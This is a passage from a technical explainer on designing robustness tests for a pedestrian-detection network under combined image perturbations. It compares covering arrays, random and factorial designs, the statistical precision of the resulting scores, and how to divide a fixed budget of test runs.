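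A team can take a middle course by limiting how many families each test may contain. With 20 families, there are 1,710 pairs of levels in which both families are present. A test with m families present covers m(m − 1)/2 of these pairs, so covering them all takes at least 570 tests with three families present in each, 171 with five, or 38 with ten. The shortest possible list may be longer than these minimums.

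For the five families in the pedestrian example, the corresponding minimums are 90 tests with two perturbations per image, 30 with three, or 15 with four. If a team finds that images with four perturbations are unrecognisable, it can still keep the list fairly short by allowing three.

### Choosing configurations at random

Building an array is worthwhile only if it does better than picking the same number of configurations at random. For the pedestrian example, 16 random tests miss any particular pair of levels with probability (15/16)¹⁶, or 36%, so they cover 64% of the pairs on average.

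The last few pairs take the most tests to cover. Covering all 160 pairs takes roughly 90 random tests on average, and the team would need about 126 for a 95% chance of doing so. In *Random testing*, Arcuri, Iqbal and Briand study how long random testing takes on average.

A team that accepts some gaps can stop testing much sooner. On average, 47 random tests cover 95% of the pairs of levels, whether there are five families, 20 or 200. *Partial Covering Arrays* examines test lists in which a few groups of families may lack some combinations, and lists in which every group may lack a few.

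Random selection compares better with arrays as the number of families rises, as Arcuri and Briand (2012) proved in *Formal analysis of the probability of interaction fault detection using random testing*. The array gets longer, so a random list of the same length has more chances to include each pair:

| Families | Tests in the array | Pairs covered by the same number of random tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
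| 5 | 16 | 64 |
| 10 | 24 | 79 |
| 20 | 32 | 87 |

Arcuri and Briand add that random testing gives a minimum chance of finding a fault of any order, even when the team cannot run a complete array. For example, 16 random tests have a 22% chance of including a particular three-way combination. The team can do slightly better by randomly shuffling the level labels in each column of the 16-test array. The array still covers every pair, and it has a 25% chance of including any particular three-way combination.

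These results assume the team may combine levels freely. With forbidden combinations, random testing can do arbitrarily worse than a covering array. Suppose a team has 11 families at four levels, and a rule allows sun glare only when the other ten are absent. There are 1,048,576 permitted configurations without glare and three with it. Tests chosen at random from these include glare about once in 350,000, whereas a pairwise array must include all three glare settings.

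### Random and combinatorial tests in practice

In the simulation study *Combinatorial testing, random testing, and adaptive random testing*, covering arrays usually hit 10% to 30% more of the failure-causing combinations than random tests when the strength of the array matched the size of the combinations. The gaps in the table above are similar, at 13 to 36 percentage points. Adaptive random testing, which chooses each test to differ from the earlier ones, could do much better than plain random testing, depending on the implementation.

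Covering arrays also tend to do better than random testing on real programs, though not always by much. Klück and colleagues cite work by Wu and colleagues on 1,683 test scenarios, in which combinatorial testing did at least as well as both kinds of random testing in 98% of cases where the tester knew the constraints.

In Klück's own comparison of emergency-braking systems, which distinguished five types of crash, each random run had as many simulations as the pairwise array. On the first system, the array produced four types and the ten random runs averaged 2.8. On the second, the array produced all five and the random runs averaged 3.1. The array also caused 77 crashes on the second system, while the random runs each caused between 18 and 49.

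Covering every pair may not be the main reason for the pairwise array's advantage. The random runs contained 80% of the pairs, and they contained 34% of the three-way combinations, compared with 42% for the array. Klück and colleagues also generated random values first and then discarded the tests that broke a rule, which can make some permitted scenes very rare. They ran only one pairwise array, and it produced only one to four crashes of each of the rarest types. Running several arrays with shuffled labels would show how much of the advantage was luck.

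The most direct recent evidence for neural networks comes from Wan and Wang's study, in which covering arrays did better than random selection, but choosing the most severe combinations did better than both. More complicated selection does not always help. Sorokin and colleagues found that neither a swarm-based search nor NSGA-II covered failures better than random tests did.

### How precise the scores are

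With more images, the team can detect smaller drops in the score, but halving the margin of error takes four times as many. For a true score of 80%, the margin is about 2.5 percentage points with 1,000 images, 1 point with 6,100 and half a point with 24,600.

These margins rely on the bell-curve approximation, which becomes inaccurate when failures are very rare. For a score r above one half, Arif and colleagues recommend more than 9r/(1 − r) images, which is 36 at 80%, 891 at 99% and almost 9,000 at 99.9%.

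An interaction effect is harder to measure than a score because it combines the sampling errors of several scores. Under the additive rule, there are four: the clean score, the two single-perturbation scores and the combined score. If all four are near 80% and each comes from a different set of 1,000 images, the margin of error for the effect is 5 points. The team would need 4,000 images per configuration to reduce that margin to 2.5 points.

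Testing many combinations also produces false alarms. If the team checks all 160 two-way combinations for unusual scores at the 5% significance level, about eight will appear unusual even if none is. A Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of checks, leaving 0.03% for each. With 1,000 images, a score of 80% would then have to change by 4.6 points, instead of 2.5, to count as unusual.

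Alternatively, the team can repeat the flagged tests on new images. Eight repeats take 8,000 runs, and on average fewer than one of the eight false alarms would recur. Reusing the original images would not work, because an unlucky sample would give the same result again.

The same problem affects the worst result in a report. If all 90 configurations of order two had a true score of 80%, the lowest of the 90 measured scores would typically be about 77%. The team should therefore measure its worst configuration again before publishing that score.

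### The same images or different ones

With 16,000 runs, the team could test 1,000 images under each of 16 configurations, or test 16,000 different images once each. Reusing the images is better for comparing configurations. Suppose the score falls from 80% to 75% when fog is added. With two separate sets of 1,000 images, the margin of error for the difference is 3.7 points. If the team uses the same 1,000 images twice, and 6% of them newly fail while 1% newly pass, the margin is 1.6 points. Each separate set would need about five times as many images to match this.

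Using different images for each configuration gives a better estimate of the overall average, because a single set of 1,000 photographs may happen to be unusually easy. In the extreme case, each image either passes under all 16 configurations or fails under all of them. Testing it 16 times then adds no information about the average, so the margin of error stays at 2.5 points. With 16,000 different images, it would be 0.6 points.

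The team can also spread its runs over many more configurations. Software can give every image its own mixture of darkness, rain and blur, so testing a new configuration takes no more work than testing a new image. If the team spreads 16,000 runs evenly over all 1,024 configurations, each gets only 15 or 16 images, and its score has a margin of error of about 20 points. But each two-way combination occurs in 64 configurations, so it gets 1,000 runs, as many as in the 16-test array. Each three-way combination gets 250 runs, while the array leaves out three-quarters of the three-way combinations.

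Spreading the runs also tests each pair with more than one combination of the other settings. High darkness and medium rain, for example, occur together with every setting of the other three families, so the team can tell whether a low score comes from the pair itself.

For image perturbations made by software, this removes much of the reason to use a covering array. An array minimises the number of distinct configurations, but the team spends its budget on runs. Arrays are more valuable when each configuration has its own cost, such as paying a person to check whether its images are recognisable or a test facility to produce a particular density of fog. In Klück's simulations, each configuration was a single run, so a shorter list saved money directly.

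Spreading the runs across configurations makes the score for each one less precise. With 15 runs per configuration, the team can still detect when the detector fails completely, since 15 failures in a row are very unlikely at a true score of 80%. But it cannot reliably distinguish a score of 70% from one of 80% in a single configuration.

### What factorial designs can estimate

In statistics, a *full factorial design* for an experiment with several factors runs every combination of their levels, and a *fractional factorial design* runs a carefully chosen subset. Both are used to estimate how much each factor, and each interaction between factors, changes the result.

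According to a NIST tutorial (2019), software testers usually prefer covering arrays because programs have many factors and a pass/fail result, and interactions between factors change which path the program takes. Traditional experiments have few factors, and interactions raise or lower a measured quantity. A network's robustness score behaves more like that quantity, so factorial designs suit it well when there are only a few families.

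Suppose each of the five families is either absent or present at medium strength. This gives 32 combinations, and the team runs the 16 in which an even number of families is present: the clean image, the ten pairs and the five sets of four. Each family is present in eight of these tests and absent in the other eight. The team estimates the effect of darkness by subtracting the average score without darkness from the average score with it.

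Every run contributes to this estimate. Its margin of error is about 1.2 points when each configuration is tested on a different set of 1,000 images. Testing one family at a time would divide the same 16,000 runs among six configurations and give a margin of 2.1 points. But the two methods measure slightly different effects. The factorial estimate is the average effect of darkness when various other perturbations are present, while the simpler method measures its effect on a clean image.

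The same 16 tests also give estimates of all ten pairwise interactions, each with a margin of 2.5 points, half the margin of an interaction estimated from four separate configurations with 1,000 images each. If the team takes logarithms of the scores first, it can measure departures from the product rule instead of the additive rule.

However, the half-sized design mixes some effects together. For example, the team cannot distinguish an interaction between darkness and rain from a three-way interaction between blur, fog and noise. It would have to assume that three-way interactions are small, or run the other 16 combinations.

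The 16-test array with four levels per family is too small to estimate interactions. Grömping calls such an array *saturated* because the overall average and the separate effects of the levels already amount to 16 unknown quantities, as many as there are tests. Any interactions distort the estimates of the separate effects, and the results don't reveal the distortion. A team with 16 configurations must therefore choose between studying three strengths of each perturbation and studying how the perturbations interact.

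### Dividing 200,000 runs

A team usually wants several of these things at once. Suppose the pedestrian team can afford 200,000 runs and has 10,000 labelled images. It could divide the budget as follows:

| Tests | Configurations | Images each | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images and single perturbations | 16 | 2,000 | 32,000 |
| All pairs | 90 | 1,000 | 90,000 |
| Every set of three families, all at medium and all at high | 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
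| Random configurations with three or more families | up to 918 | about 44 | 40,000 |
| Reserve for repeats and follow-up tests | – | – | 18,000 |

The clean and single-perturbation tests get more images because the team uses each of their scores in many comparisons. With this allocation, the margin of error for an interaction between two perturbations is 3.9 points if each test uses different images and scores are near 80%. After correcting for 90 comparisons, the team could detect interactions of about 7 points or more. Using the same images in every test would usually make the comparisons more precise.

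The 20 triples are meant to catch failures that occur only when three families are combined. They test only two of the 27 choices of levels for each set of three, so the random configurations have to cover the rest. Each three-way combination with all three families present gets about 700 of the 40,000 random runs. The team should predict the scores of these configurations from the single and paired tests, then compare the predictions with the results. If the predictions are poor, it should move more of the next budget to higher-order combinations.

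The reserve is enough to check four suspicious pairs on new images, with 2,000 runs left over. Each check uses 4,000 runs: 1,000 with both perturbations, 1,000 with each one alone and 1,000 with neither.

This division depends on several assumptions:

- Every run costs the same, and a new configuration needs no preparation.
- Most of the combined images are still recognisable. If high levels often hide the pedestrian, the team should replace the high triples with low ones and limit the random configurations to three families.
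- Scores for isolated pairs are worth more than scores for crowded images, perhaps because the car rarely meets four or five perturbations at once.
- The team weights all configurations equally. If it knows how often each kind of weather occurs, it should draw the random configurations in those proportions when estimating average performance.

The third assumption matters most. Without it, the team could spread the whole budget over all 1,024 configurations, with about 195 images each. Each configuration's score would have a margin of error of 5.6 points, and the averages for pairs and triples would be much more precise. But only a tenth of the runs would have fewer than three perturbations.

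As families are added, the tests of isolated pairs soon become too imprecise. If the team spends all 200,000 runs on configurations with up to two families, each configuration gets about 1,890 images when there are five families in total, 459 when there are ten and 113 when there are 20. The margin of error for a score of 80% rises from 1.8 to 3.7 and then 7.4 percentage points.

For 20 families, the team could instead choose a random configuration for each run, with each family present 15% of the time and its three levels equally likely. Images would then have three perturbations on average. Each pair of levels from two different families would occur in about 500 runs, compared with 113 in the list of isolated pairs. The margin of error would fall to about 3.5 points, but these runs would also contain 2.7 other perturbations on average.
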